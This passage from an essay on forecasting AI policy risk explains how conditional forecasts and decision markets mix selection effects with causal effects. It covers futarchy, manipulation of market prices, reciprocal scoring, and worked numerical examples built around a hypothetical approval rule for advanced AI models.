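Another of the workshop's results suggests an error in the opposite direction. Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027, and gave a 5% chance to API restrictions together with export controls, which would make it illegal to publish the most powerful models. Taken at face value, five sevenths of the worlds with API restrictions also have export controls. The median risk with both policies was 60%. If p is the risk with API restrictions alone, then

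67 = 5/7 × 60 + 2/7 × p

which gives p = 84.5%. On these figures, API restrictions alone would lower the risk by about 5 points from 90%, and most of the 23-point gap would come from the export controls that tend to accompany them. This is only a rough calculation, because medians from a handful of people need not fit together. If the chance of both policies were 4% instead of 5%, p would be 76%. But it shows that a forecast conditional on one policy can include the effects of others that the same political mood would produce.

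### Remedies in the wording

The most direct remedy is to give an outside reason for the policy, as in the story of the senator's flight, and tell forecasters not to infer anything from the policy's adoption. For the approval rule, researchers could add:

> The Senate holds the deciding vote on 1 June 2027. The rule passes by one vote because party leaders win over a senator by promising money for a port in the senator's home state. The senator's choice has nothing to do with AI. For anything that may have happened before the vote, including AI accidents and secret warnings, use the same probabilities as if you did not know the result.

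In the baseline version, the senator turns down the offer and the rule fails by one vote. The last sentence of the passage states the weights P(z) in ordinary language. Forecasters can still believe an incident may happen before June 2027, but they have to think it equally likely in both versions.

Karger and colleagues suggest assuming that the policy starts immediately. This rules out future incidents as causes of the policy, but not hidden causes that already exist. Dynomight gives the example of traders betting on a company's share price two years ahead if it fires its chief executive next month. If there are rumours that a new owner hates the chief executive and wants to ruin the company, a dismissal would suggest that the rumours are true, so the traders' forecast would fall even if everyone agreed that the chief executive was terrible. Similarly, forecasters who had to assume that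 Congress would pass a strict AI law tomorrow might suspect that officials had seen something alarming in secret.

Evidence from financial markets shows how much an outside factor can change an estimate. During the 2004 US election campaign, share prices rose and fell with George W. Bush's chances of re-election, and several commentators inferred that a Bush victory would raise the stock market by about 20%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, point out that bad economic news was lowering both share prices and Bush's chances. They looked at moments when his chances changed for reasons unrelated to the economy. During and just after the third debate, his chances fell by 3 percentage points and share prices barely moved, which put the effect of his re-election between −9.3% and +2.7%. On election night, misleading exit polls and then the real results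 moved his chances much further, giving estimates of +4% and +2.5%, which suggests that most of the 20% had come from selection.

Survey designers can't arrange a debate, so they rely on forecasters to follow the instruction. The democracy experiment suggests that a story like the senator's will help more than a general reassurance.

#### Fixing the same history

Researchers can avoid relying on the instruction by asking about each history separately. In the warning-incident example, they would ask for the four risks in the table and the chance of an incident, then apply the weights themselves. Forecasters would then always know what came before the policy they are asked to imagine. Their answers would also show whether the policy reduces risk more after an incident, which can't be seen from a single contrast.

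The difficulty is that the number of histories doubles with each yes-or-no event, so ten events would make 1,024 histories and require 2,048 forecasts. Anders_H raises this objection to markets and adds that people may disagree about which events matter, or change their minds later. A survey can probably handle two or three events at most. For a federal AI law, a serious AI incident and an agreement between the United States and China would be sensible choices.

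The events also have to come before the policy. If researchers told forecasters to assume that no AI-assisted attack occurs in the year *after* the law passes, the forecasts would leave out some of the harm the law is supposed to prevent, and the law would look less useful.

This remedy works because selection depends on what forecasters don't know. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that the conditional and causal estimates differ only when decision makers use information that market prices lack. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he writes that the problem arises when new information arrives after prices are set but before the decision is made. A forecast on the morning of a vote should therefore be less biased by selection than one made two years earlier, provided that legislators have no important secrets. If they do, as may happen with classified warnings about AI,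 no list of public events can fully correct the forecast.

#### Asking why the policy passed

When researchers don't know which events to fix, they can ask forecasters what probably led to the policy. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk given the policy at 4.3%. When asked why the government would have acted, the forecaster gives a two-thirds chance that there was an incident, and puts the risk at 6% in that case. The risk must average 1% in the remaining third of cases. If the forecaster also gives incidents a 20% chance overall, researchers can replace the two-thirds weight with 20% and recover the causal figure of 2.0%. To estimate the policy's effect, they need the same answers for the world without the policy.

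An open question can also reveal causes the researchers never considered, such as a change of leadership at a major AI company. But the calculation is sensitive to small errors. If the forecaster had rounded 4.3% to 4%, it would put the risk without an incident at zero. It is therefore safer to use the reasons to choose which histories to fix, then ask for the risk in each one directly.

#### Randomizing the policy

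If a coin toss decides whether a policy takes effect, the policy's adoption is not evidence about the danger. Dynomight describes a way to do this without leaving every decision to chance. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and the decision-maker chooses freely. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. Hanson suggests instead randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise have gone ahead. Cancelling a planned change usually does less harm than making one that nobody wanted. Hanson says this should produce good estimates for the world without the change, but the estimates for the world with it could still be biased.

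Congress is unlikely to decide at random whether to pass an AI law, and few people would want it to, but randomizing the details is more practical. If a regulator has enough staff to test only 20 of the 40 models that companies release in a year, it could choose them by lottery. Researchers could then ask how many security flaws outsiders will find in the tested models and how many in the rest. They would learn little from the lottery about catastrophes, which are too rare to show up in 40 models, and nothing about whether the law makes companies more careful in general.

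### When the plain conditional forecast is the right one

Someone who can't influence a policy may want P(Y|X). *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* uses the example of stained fingers, which predict lung cancer because smokers tend to have them. Cleaning someone's fingers wouldn't reduce their risk of cancer, but an insurer could still use the stains to estimate it. Similarly, if the warning incident is secret, an insurer that sees a government suddenly adopt the safety policy should raise its estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from 2.9%, the average over all the worlds in the example, to 4.3%. If it used the causal figure of 2.0%, it would charge too little.

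Some philosophers go further and argue that decision-makers should use conditional probabilities. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news, while *causal decision theory* recommends the act with the best effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the best-known test of these theories, Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a transparent box. It has also put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only the closed box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and the second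 box adds $1,000 either way.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrational people. The dispute is still open. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, argues that an altruist who is unsure which theory is right should follow the evidential one when the two conflict, even if the causal theory seems considerably more likely.

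Applied crudely to the warning-incident example, evidential decision theory would recommend that a government reject the policy, because a 2.4% risk is better news than a 4.3% risk. The philosopher David Lewis criticised the theory for recommending this sort of behaviour, which he called managing the news and compared to an ostrich's. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with his criticism but think that Newcomb's problem does not prove it, since some rival theories also recommend taking one box.

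Evidential theorists have a good reply to the incident case. A government normally knows whether an incident has happened and why it is inclined to act, so it learns nothing more about the danger from its own decision. After an incident it would compare 6% with 10%, and without one it would compare 1% with 2%. Both theories then recommend the policy if its drawbacks are small enough. Philosophers call this the "tickle" defence, and Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that it works when people deliberate properly. A survey has to give forecasters the same knowledge by specifying the history, because they don't know what the government will know when it decides.

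The two theories can still give different answers when two governments think alike. Suppose the United States and China are each deciding in secret whether to cap computing power. The risk of a catastrophe is 8% with no cap, 7% if only one country has a cap and 3% if both do. American officials think their own government is 50% likely to adopt a cap. They put the chance of a Chinese cap at 60% if it does and 20% if it doesn't, purely because the two governments reason in similar ways. An evidential theorist would expect a risk of 4.6% with an American cap and 7.8% without one, a reduction of 3.2 points. A causal theorist would hold the chance of a Chinese cap at its overall value of 40%, which gives 5.4% and 7.6%, a reduction of 2.2 points. If the cap had to remove 2.5 points to be worth adopting, only the evidential theorist would adopt it. But if China could see the American cap and respond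 to it, its response would be an effect of the cap, and both theorists would count it.

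## What conditional and decision markets teach

Researchers can ask survey respondents to ignore whatever a law's adoption would reveal, but traders in a conditional prediction market would lose money by ignoring it. To fix this, Hanson has proposed letting the prices in these markets decide what a government does. If nothing else influences the decision, adoption should no longer signal secret warnings or a change in political mood. Hanson and his critics disagree about how far this works, and their dispute matters for surveys too, because some of the distortion comes from how the bets pay rather than from politics.

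### How the bets pay

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a catastrophic AI-assisted attack happens by the end of 2030 and nothing if it doesn't. If Congress fails to pass the approval rule for advanced AI models, buyers get their money back. Write q for the chance that the rule passes, p for the chance of an attack if it does, and x for the price. A buyer's expected profit is

q × (p − x)

A trader who thinks p is 5% should buy at any price below 5 cents and sell at any price above it, whatever the value of q. The price should therefore settle near the traders' estimate of the risk if the rule passes. A second contract, with refunds if the rule *does* pass, gives their estimate of the risk if it doesn't. Subtracting the second price from the first gives a policy contrast, including any selection effect.

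The same probability can come from a market without refunds. Hanson's slide deck *Conditional Markets* divides a dollar into four tickets, one for each combination of war or no war and US troops moving or not. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so a bank can sell the set for $1 without risk. If the "troops move and war follows" ticket trades at 6 cents, and it and the "troops move and no war follows" ticket together cost 30 cents, the prices imply a 6/30, or 20%, chance of war if troops move.

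Hanson calls government by such markets *futarchy*. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article in the prediction site Manifold's newsletter, describes how it would work. Citizens use ordinary democratic methods to decide how to measure national welfare, traders bet on what that measure would be with and without each proposal, and the government adopts the proposals that traders expect to raise it. Hanson has also suggested milder versions, in which legislators use the prices only as advice, or the prices can only block a bill.

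### A coin that nobody tosses unless it looks good

In 2025 Dynomight argued that putting prices in charge doesn't turn conditional probabilities into causal ones. The argument starts with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose the coin is equally likely to land heads 20% or 60% of the time, so the average chance of heads is 40%. A contract pays $1 for heads. After people have bought it, a laboratory tests the coin, and the organiser tosses it only if the tests show the 60% figure. Otherwise buyers get their money back. The expected profit is

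0.5 × (0.60 − x) + 0.5 × 0

which is zero when x is 60 cents. The contract is worth 60 cents, although a toss made today would have only a 40% chance of heads.

A law can resemble this coin. Suppose a licensing law would stop either 20% or 60% of attacks, with equal probability, and Congress will pass it only if a pilot scheme shows the higher figure. A forecaster asked what share of attacks the law would stop if passed should answer 60%. That figure is right for planning once the law exists, but a legislator who could pass it today, without waiting for the pilot, should expect it to stop 40% on average.

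Dynomight then replaces the laboratory with other traders. The organiser tosses the coin only if the contract's price ends above 50 cents. Since other traders may know something about the coin, a high closing price is evidence that the coin is good. Someone who thinks the chance of heads is 40% can therefore pay a little more than 40 cents, because the toss is more likely to happen when the coin is better than they thought.

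The distortion can also change which option looks best. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will toss whichever coin has the more expensive contract and refund bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice for anyone who has to choose now, but a trader may pay more for B's contract. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, they will bid its price up and the bet will pay. If they discover that it always lands tails, they will sell, and the trader will get a refund.

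A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, ran this as a real market, with the truth about coin B due to come out 24 hours before trading closed. As *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports, traders quickly pushed coin B to 90%. That price makes sense if they expected the market to toss the right coin most of the time after the truth came out. If α is the chance that it tosses the wrong one, a contract on B is worth

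0.59 × (1 − α) / [0.59 × (1 − α) + 0.41 × α]

or 90 cents when α is about 14%. The early price was a poor guide to coin B's chances at that moment, but the final prices, after the truth came out, ranked the coins correctly.

Dynomight also claims that no change in the payouts can fix the problem as long as buyers get refunds when the price ends too low. Suppose two traders both give the first coin an even chance of passing its tests, and both expect 60% heads if it passes. One expects 20% heads if it fails and the other expects 50%, so their overall estimates are 40% and 55%. Any payout depends only on cases where the coin passes, and the traders agree about those cases. The same bid is therefore best for both, so their bids can't reveal that their overall estimates differ.

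### Price, then information, then decision

Hanson first replied that traders and decision-makers with the same information would agree on the conditional probabilities, so decision-makers can safely use whichever probabilities win bets. A critic answered that even traders who care only about what a policy causes have to bet on what happens in worlds where it passes, because the contract pays only in those worlds. Both points are sound. The conditional and causal probabilities are equal when the decision reveals nothing that traders didn't already know, but in all the coin examples, traders learn something later.

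In his later reply, Hanson concedes that prices in both of Dynomight's two-coin examples would be badly biased, because information arrives after prices are set but before the decision is made. To avoid this, his *Decision Selection Bias* recommends announcing a short period in which prices will count, and paying more for information just before that period so that traders don't hold anything back. It also recommends letting people with inside knowledge of the decision trade.

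Other defenders of decision markets point out that the distortion fades for a bid that would trigger the decision. If a trader who believes the chance of heads is 40% accidentally pushes the price from 40 to 51 cents five minutes before the close, they should sell. The organiser is about to toss the coin only because of their bid, so the higher price is no evidence that somebody has found out the coin is good. On this view, the price of an option that is far behind can be much too high without doing any harm. For example, a contract on a patient's survival if doctors amputate a leg might have a high price because doctors would amputate only if scans showed it was the best treatment, but nobody will amputate merely because of that price. To push an option into the lead, a trader needs a good reason to think it is actually better.

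Hanson's reply is strong when everyone knows the closing time, and Dynomight accepts that the last bidder should bid honestly. It is weaker when trading might end at any moment. In the second example Hanson replied to, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30 each day. If it is 1, trading ends. If it is 2, everyone learns the truth about coin B. Otherwise, nothing happens. So there is a 50% chance that everyone learns the truth before trading ends.

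Suppose coin B costs slightly less than coin A's 60 cents, and a trader considers paying 61 cents for B, which would put it ahead. If trading ends first, they lose 2 cents on average, because B has a 59% chance of heads. If the truth comes out first, they gain 39 cents with probability 0.59 and otherwise get a refund, for an average of 23 cents. They should buy. With B ahead, its contract is worth

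0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 74 cents

because B will be tossed if trading ends first, or if the truth comes out and B is the good kind. Half the time the organiser will toss B before anyone knows which kind it is.

That mistake means tossing a coin that is only one percentage point worse, but the same market could lead to a much larger mistake. If coin B had only a 45% chance of being the good kind, its contract would be worth 0.45/0.725, or 62 cents. That is still more than coin A's contract, so whenever trading ended before the truth came out, the organiser would toss coin B, which is 15 percentage points worse than coin A.

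For a choice with no fixed date, Hanson suggests running a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. This works for a company or ministry that controls its own timetable. It is harder to use in a legislature, where an AI incident could force a sudden vote while traders are still waiting for test results.

*Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 column on prediction markets, proposes a second set of markets in which traders predict what the conditional prices will be the day before an election. By then everyone will know most of what might influence the vote. In the earlier warning-incident example, prices the day before the decision would already reflect whether an incident had happened. Traders predicting those prices in advance should therefore expect averages of 2.0% with the policy and 3.6% without it, which are the causal figures. The column acknowledges that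 the method can't remove the influence of facts that stay hidden until after the vote.

People can also deliberately arrange for information to arrive between the price and the decision. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* considers organisations that issue a digital token and adopt a proposal if traders expect it to raise the token's price by at least 2%. In its example, somebody requests $600,000 for an advertising campaign that would bring in $1.2 million if a major exchange joins, which has a 20% chance, and $100,000 otherwise. On average, the campaign loses $280,000. But if the news about the exchange will arrive during trading, the proposal will mostly pass in worlds where the exchange has joined, so traders may price it as profitable from the start. A proposer can therefore gain by leaving an important detail unsettled. The sponsor of an AI bill could do the same by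 leaving the bill's enforcement powers to a late amendment.

### Signals that traders create themselves

Hanson considers serious selection effects rare in decision markets. In *Decision Selection Bias* he constructs a case where a selection effect makes a company keep a chief executive it should dismiss, but he had to choose the worst possible relationship between the company's share value if the executive stays and its value if the executive is dismissed. Most of the other relationships he tried did little damage.

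The essay that imagined a bronze bull in Times Square argues that the bias would be common, even without secrets or politicians. If traders believe that the statue will be approved only in good times, their belief can be self-fulfilling. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, national welfare is 100 in good times and 90 in bad ones, and the statue would lower welfare by 1. Traders approve it in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times. Expected welfare is then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 − 1, or 97, if they approve the statue, and 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 90, or 92, if they reject it, so the statue seems to add 5 points.

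According to the essay, such a convention lasts because it saves traders money. A trader who learns that bad times are coming can put everything on rejection, instead of betting on both approval and rejection knowing that one bet will be refunded. The essay calls futarchy parasitic because traders profit from their knowledge of the economy while the public pays for the statue. It adds that the problem would be worst when people know little about the economy, which is when markets should be most useful.

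The earlier point about bids that trigger a decision applies here too. For example, the statue might be about to win approval, with approval contracts at 97 and rejection contracts at 92, when there is an 80% chance of good times and welfare without the statue would average 98. A rich trader could buy rejection contracts until their price passed 97. The government would then reject the statue, and the trader would collect about 98 for each contract, having paid between 92 and a little over 97. So the convention should break down if a trader has enough money and others don't outbid them. But *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* explains why a well-informed trader might instead buy approval contracts cheaply and place an order to sell near the price at which the proposal passes. This trader would make a profit and strengthen the bias. Theory alone doesn't settle which kind of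 trader would prevail, and Hanson says he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

### Why every option needs a chance

Even without selection effects, traders may lie to influence the decision. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) gives the example of a manager hiring one of two software developers. The market puts the chance of finishing on time at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert thinks the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B, nobody finds out how A would have done, and the expert earns nothing for improving the forecast for A. If the expert pretends that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert expects a reward. The lie about B is not penalized, because B's market is cancelled and traders neither gain nor lose in a cancelled market, as *Manipulation in Conditional Decision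 Markets* also points out.

Othman and Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010 by studying a decision-maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. They found that payments can lead a single expert to reveal which option is best. When several experts forecast in turn, however, no scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for all of them.

Chen and colleagues extend the result to any decision rule that ever gives an option zero chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option that the government will certainly reject. Both expect the same payment from any given report, because the payment never depends on what that option would have done. The same report is therefore best for both, although their honest reports would differ. Honest forecasting can be the uniquely best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

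Their solution is to divide each payment by the chance of the option that the decision-maker ends up choosing. Write d for the chance of option A and s for the payment that an expert would earn in an ordinary prediction market for a forecast about A. The expected payment is

d × (s / d) = s

Experts then expect the same reward however likely A is, so they gain nothing by steering the decision. This guarantee covers each forecast on its own, but someone who forecasts several times may still try to mislead others early on and profit from their mistakes later.

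The same method corrects the price of the coin that was tossed only after good test results. Suppose the organiser now tosses it 99% of the time after a good result and 1% of the time after a bad one. Without scaling, the contract is worth 0.99 × 60 + 0.01 × 20, or 59.6 cents, so a small amount of randomness barely helps. With scaling, a trader's gain or loss counts 100 times over when the organiser tosses the coin after a bad result. The expected profit becomes

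0.5 × (0.60 − x) + 0.5 × (0.20 − x)

and the contract is worth 40 cents, the true average.

#### The price of a 1% chance

Randomization at 1% means the government must sometimes do what it believes is worse. Suppose the approval rule would lower the chance of an attack that would do $500 billion of damage by 2 percentage points. Rejecting the rule would then cost an expected $10 billion, so a 1% chance of rejecting it has an expected cost of $100 million. If the damage would be $100 trillion, the same 1% chance has an expected cost of $20 billion. A government that made 20 decisions this way would have an 18% chance of making at least one choice it thought was wrong.

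The other drawback is the size of the payments. An expert who would earn $1,000 in an ordinary market would earn $100,000 if the 1% option came up, and an expert who forecast badly would owe a similarly enlarged amount. Reducing the chance to 0.1% would make the wrong law less likely but raise the payment to $1 million. Chen and colleagues show that the organiser's worst possible loss grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero.

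*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that experts don't need to know each option's exact chance of being chosen, but they must trust that every option has some chance. Traders are unlikely to believe that Congress would enact a law it considers dangerous because a lottery selected it. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) treats the need to choose options with worse forecasts as a serious inefficiency and tries to avoid it by using other people's forecasts in place of outcomes that nobody can observe.

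Some defenders of decision markets would decide 0.1% of cases at random and refund the bets in all the others, a version of Dynomight's die-rolling scheme. Traders would have little reason to research a bet that would nearly always be refunded. One answer is to run 1,000 markets together and announce that only one, chosen at random, will count. Traders could then use the same money in all of them.

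The bronze bull essay objects that this makes manipulation cheap. Suppose an AI company would gain $100 million if Congress rejected a testing rule. A coin toss decides 1% of cases, and in the rest Congress follows the prices 80% of the time. By pushing the prices against the rule, the company gains an expected 0.99 × 0.8 × $100 million, or about $79 million. Its bets stand only if a coin toss decides the case and goes against the rule, a 0.5% chance. The company could therefore stake $15.8 billion, lose all of it whenever the bets stood, and break even on average. Honest traders could bet against the company, but they too would collect only 0.5% of the time. They could match the company's stake more easily if they could use the same money across many markets, but their profit from any one question would still be small.

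### Trials and practical problems

Besides the coin market, Manifold users tried a decision market on rock-paper-scissors. A user called Tumbles fixed each move in advance, and traders then bet on whether they would win the match if they played rock, paper or scissors. They played whichever option had the highest price and won a best-of-seven match 4–3. A player choosing at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is almost no evidence about whether decision markets work.

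Ford ran a more serious trial in the mid-2000s. Employees bet on whether customers would like particular car features if the company tested them in market research. The economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that low and middling prices were much too optimistic, and that features whose price fell below the starting level never reached the required level of interest. The bronze bull essay suggests a selection effect may be the reason, since employees may have assumed that Ford would test only promising ideas. But Ford later told the economists that it had never shown some of the features to customers and may have refunded those bets instead of settling them as failures. Counting such features as failures would make prices look too optimistic even if traders had estimated every conditional probability correctly.

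#### Bets that nobody bothers to make

Traders have little reason to correct the price of a contract they expect to be refunded. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* describes a trader who sees a price of 10%, thinks 5% is right and leaves it alone because the condition probably won't be met. An extreme price on a contract conditional on an unlikely AI law may therefore mean only that nobody has tried to correct it.

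Markets have trouble pricing small risks even when the law is certain to pass, because traders earn too little by correcting the price. Suppose the contract on a catastrophic attack costs 3 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 1 cent. To bet against it, they must set aside 97 cents for an expected gain of 2 cents, a return of about 2% by the end of 2030. A savings account paying 4% a year would earn 17% in four years.

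*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* makes a similar complaint about a contract on war that costs 50 cents, should cost 80 and has an even chance of a refund. That example is less convincing, because the expected return is 30%, which is more than five years of interest at 4% would earn. The delay matters most for rare catastrophes, where traders can make only a few cents of profit even when the market's probability is badly wrong. Hanson's full design would reduce the problem by letting traders bet with assets that earn a return in the meantime, such as shares in an index fund, but a gain of 2 cents would still pay for very little research into AI.

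#### Vague proposals and disputed results

Vagueness also discourages people from correcting a price. In another example from *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a proposer wants $750,000 for a business deal but keeps the partners and terms secret. A sceptic who bets against the proposal would make $26,000 if the hidden terms are bad and lose $60,000 if they are good. Even with a 60% chance that the terms are bad, the sceptic's expected loss is $8,400, so the sceptic stays out and the price remains too high. Survey respondents still give an answer when a policy is vague, and researchers can ask them which policy they had in mind.

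People can also manipulate the baseline. The same post describes a hypothetical supplier who threatens to withdraw support if an organisation rejects an overpriced grant. The market price conditional on rejection falls, so the grant looks good in comparison and the organisation pays. An AI company could similarly make a subsidy look valuable by threatening to move its laboratories abroad if Congress refuses. The forecasts might be accurate, but a government that always acted on them would encourage more threats.

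Traders may disagree about what happened even after the event. On 3 January 2026 the United States bombed Venezuela, captured President Maduro and said it would run the country, a claim it later withdrew. *Mantic Monday* reports that Polymarket ruled this was not an invasion, because its rules required "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Traders who had bet on an invasion were unhappy. Shortly before a contract about a Ukrainian town reached its deadline, somebody altered a respected research institute's war map to show a false Russian advance. Polymarket paid out based on the map, and the false advance then disappeared from it.

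Disputes are rare among the roughly 6,000 markets that Polymarket and Kalshi resolve each month, and most are honest disagreements about ambiguous rules, according to the column. An AI policy contract would be more open to dispute than most, because traders could disagree about both whether Congress had passed the specified rule and whether AI had caused the attack.

### What carries over to surveys on AI policy

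A survey has an advantage over a conditional market because its organisers can ask for the policy counterfactual directly. They lose some of that advantage if they pay experts for accuracy only when the law passes. In the warning-incident example, the most accurate forecast if the law passes is 4.3%, but a legislator deciding in advance needs the causal figure of 2.0%. An expert who answered 2.0% would expect to earn less than one who answered 4.3%.

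The coin examples show that the histories researchers ask about separately should also cover anything important that everyone will learn before the vote, such as the result of a pilot scheme. Researchers could adapt the second-stage markets in *Mantic Monday* to a survey by asking experts what they expect the panel to forecast on the morning of the vote, both with and without the law.

Randomization is hard to apply to national AI laws, since nobody can enact one by lottery. Without it, the incentive results show that no payment based on outcomes can make honest forecasts of every rejected law uniquely best for experts. Chen and colleagues also assume that experts care only about their payments, but many AI experts work for companies that a law would affect or have strong views about which law should pass. If a ministry promised to adopt whichever policy received the lowest median risk forecast,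 these experts would have a reason to exaggerate the risk under policies they opposed. The ministry can weaken that incentive by treating the forecasts as advice, reading the experts' reasons, and comparing answers from people with different interests.

Markets can still supply part of what a survey needs. An ordinary market on whether an AI incident will happen before June 2027 has no refunds and pays out soon. Traders can estimate how likely each history is, while experts forecast the risk after each history with and without a policy. With the earlier figures and a market price of 20% for an incident, the policy lowers the estimated risk from 3.6% to 2.0%. If the price rose to 30% and the expert answers stayed the same, the estimated risk would be 4.4% without the policy and 2.5% with it. The estimated benefit would grow from 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points without another survey.

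## How to reward and check forecasts of worlds that never occur

Congress will either pass the approval rule for advanced AI models or reject it, so at most one of the two forecasts in a policy contrast can be checked against what happens. Organisers therefore have no result they can use to reward a good estimate of the contrast or expose a bad one.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviewed more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can verify. Forecasters of catastrophe also have an incentive to understate the risk, because they may not collect their reward if the catastrophe happens. For example, an employee who will earn a bonus next quarter for accurately predicting whether the firm goes bankrupt does best to report no risk, because a bankrupt firm pays no bonuses. An expert who expects payment in 2031 for a forecast of a global catastrophe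 has much the same incentive.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

In 2021 Karger and colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring*, which lets organisers pay for such forecasts within days:

1. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and splits them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
2. Everyone forecasts the same quantities, such as the risk of an attack with and without the approval rule. Members can share evidence within their own team.
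3. The organiser works out each team's median forecast.
4. The organiser pays each forecaster according to the squared difference between their forecast and the *other* team's median. The smaller the difference, the higher the payment.

If Team B's median is 3%, a member of Team A who answers 4% has a squared error of 1, and one who answers 6% has a squared error of 9.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other might guess at each other's opinions instead of researching the question. Karger and colleagues address this worry with an example from game theory. Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Any of the three answers can be an equilibrium, meaning that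 nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie both say zero, Anna would lose the prize if she did the research and gave a different answer.

Suppose Anna always does the research, whatever the others do, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group will. Then only an answer of 500 million can win, so they do the research too. This argument assumes that at least one forecaster is diligent and the others know it, that the prize is worth the effort, and that people who do the research expect others who do it to reach the same answer. It also assumes that nobody can arrange answers in advance with a friend on the other team.

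Karger and colleagues say the argument holds for any number of forecasters, but it depends on the all-or-nothing prize. Under the payment rule they recommend, one diligent person can't move a team's median. If 11 of the 12 members of each team answer zero, both medians are zero, and the lazy members earn the most by continuing to answer zero. To rule this out, roughly half of each team would have to be diligent. That is reasonable to assume of people with long records of accuracy, but riskier to assume of a newly recruited panel.

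### When everyone has read the same report

A second model in the paper allows for forecasters who also care about the truth. Each one tries to maximise

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f is the forecast, θ is the truth and f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts. α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is how much they care about the prize, and C(e) is the cost of effort. The forecaster does best by reporting an average of their estimate of the truth and their guess at f̄, weighted by α and π. If all forecasters have independent and unbiased evidence and know nothing else, a forecaster's best guess at f̄ is their own estimate. They should therefore report it honestly, and a bigger prize makes them work harder on it.

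Honesty stops being the best strategy when forecasters also share a source. Suppose a well-known report says that the approval rule would lower the risk by 1 percentage point, while one forecaster's own research suggests 5 points. The two are equally reliable, so the honest answer is 3 points. But everyone else has read the report too, which makes it a better guide to their answers than to the truth. Let w be the weight that private evidence deserves and r the share of motivation that comes from the prize, or π/(α + π). In equilibrium, forecasters give their own evidence a weight of

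(1 − r)w / (1 − rw)

With w = 0.5 and r = 0.8, this is one sixth, so the forecaster answers about 1.7 points. If they cared only about the prize, they would repeat the report.

Lehmann illustrates the same weakness with a game in which players earn rewards for giving a picture the same label as other players. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because few others will know the species.

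Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This works for public evidence if whoever finds it can convince their team. It doesn't help with an AI company's confidential test results, which employees can't share with the teams.

### A test on questions with answers

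Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would soon have known answers. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people from the survey site Prolific to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. Everyone earned $5 and could win one of five $100 prizes. One group competed to be closest to the actual outcomes, and another to be closest to a panel of superforecasters. A lottery decided the winners in the control group. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and also competed to be closest to the actual outcomes.

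The table shows each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | People | Error in central forecast | Error across the full range | Median time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (control) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Paid for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
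| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

For central forecasts, rewarding people for matching the superforecasters worked about as well as rewarding them for matching outcomes, and both groups clearly beat the control group. Across the full range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the people rewarded for matching the superforecasters did slightly but significantly worse. This difference matters for AI risk because the extremes are often the main concern. Skill made more difference than payment, since on central forecasts the superforecasters beat the group with the same incentive by 0.34, while that group beat the control group by only 0.19.

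The experiment does not test the most doubtful part of the method. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting a separate panel whose rewards depended on the outcomes. Their target was therefore tied to what actually happened, which would not be true of two teams predicting each other's views on an AI law. The instructions also said that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible.

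That advice may have helped by itself. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, people whose donations were real gave 44% of their earnings, while people facing a hypothetical choice said they would give 77%. When researchers told another group that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the scoring, the figure was 47%. Lehmann warns that such assurances can be false when nobody can check the answers, and that respondents may eventually stop believing them.

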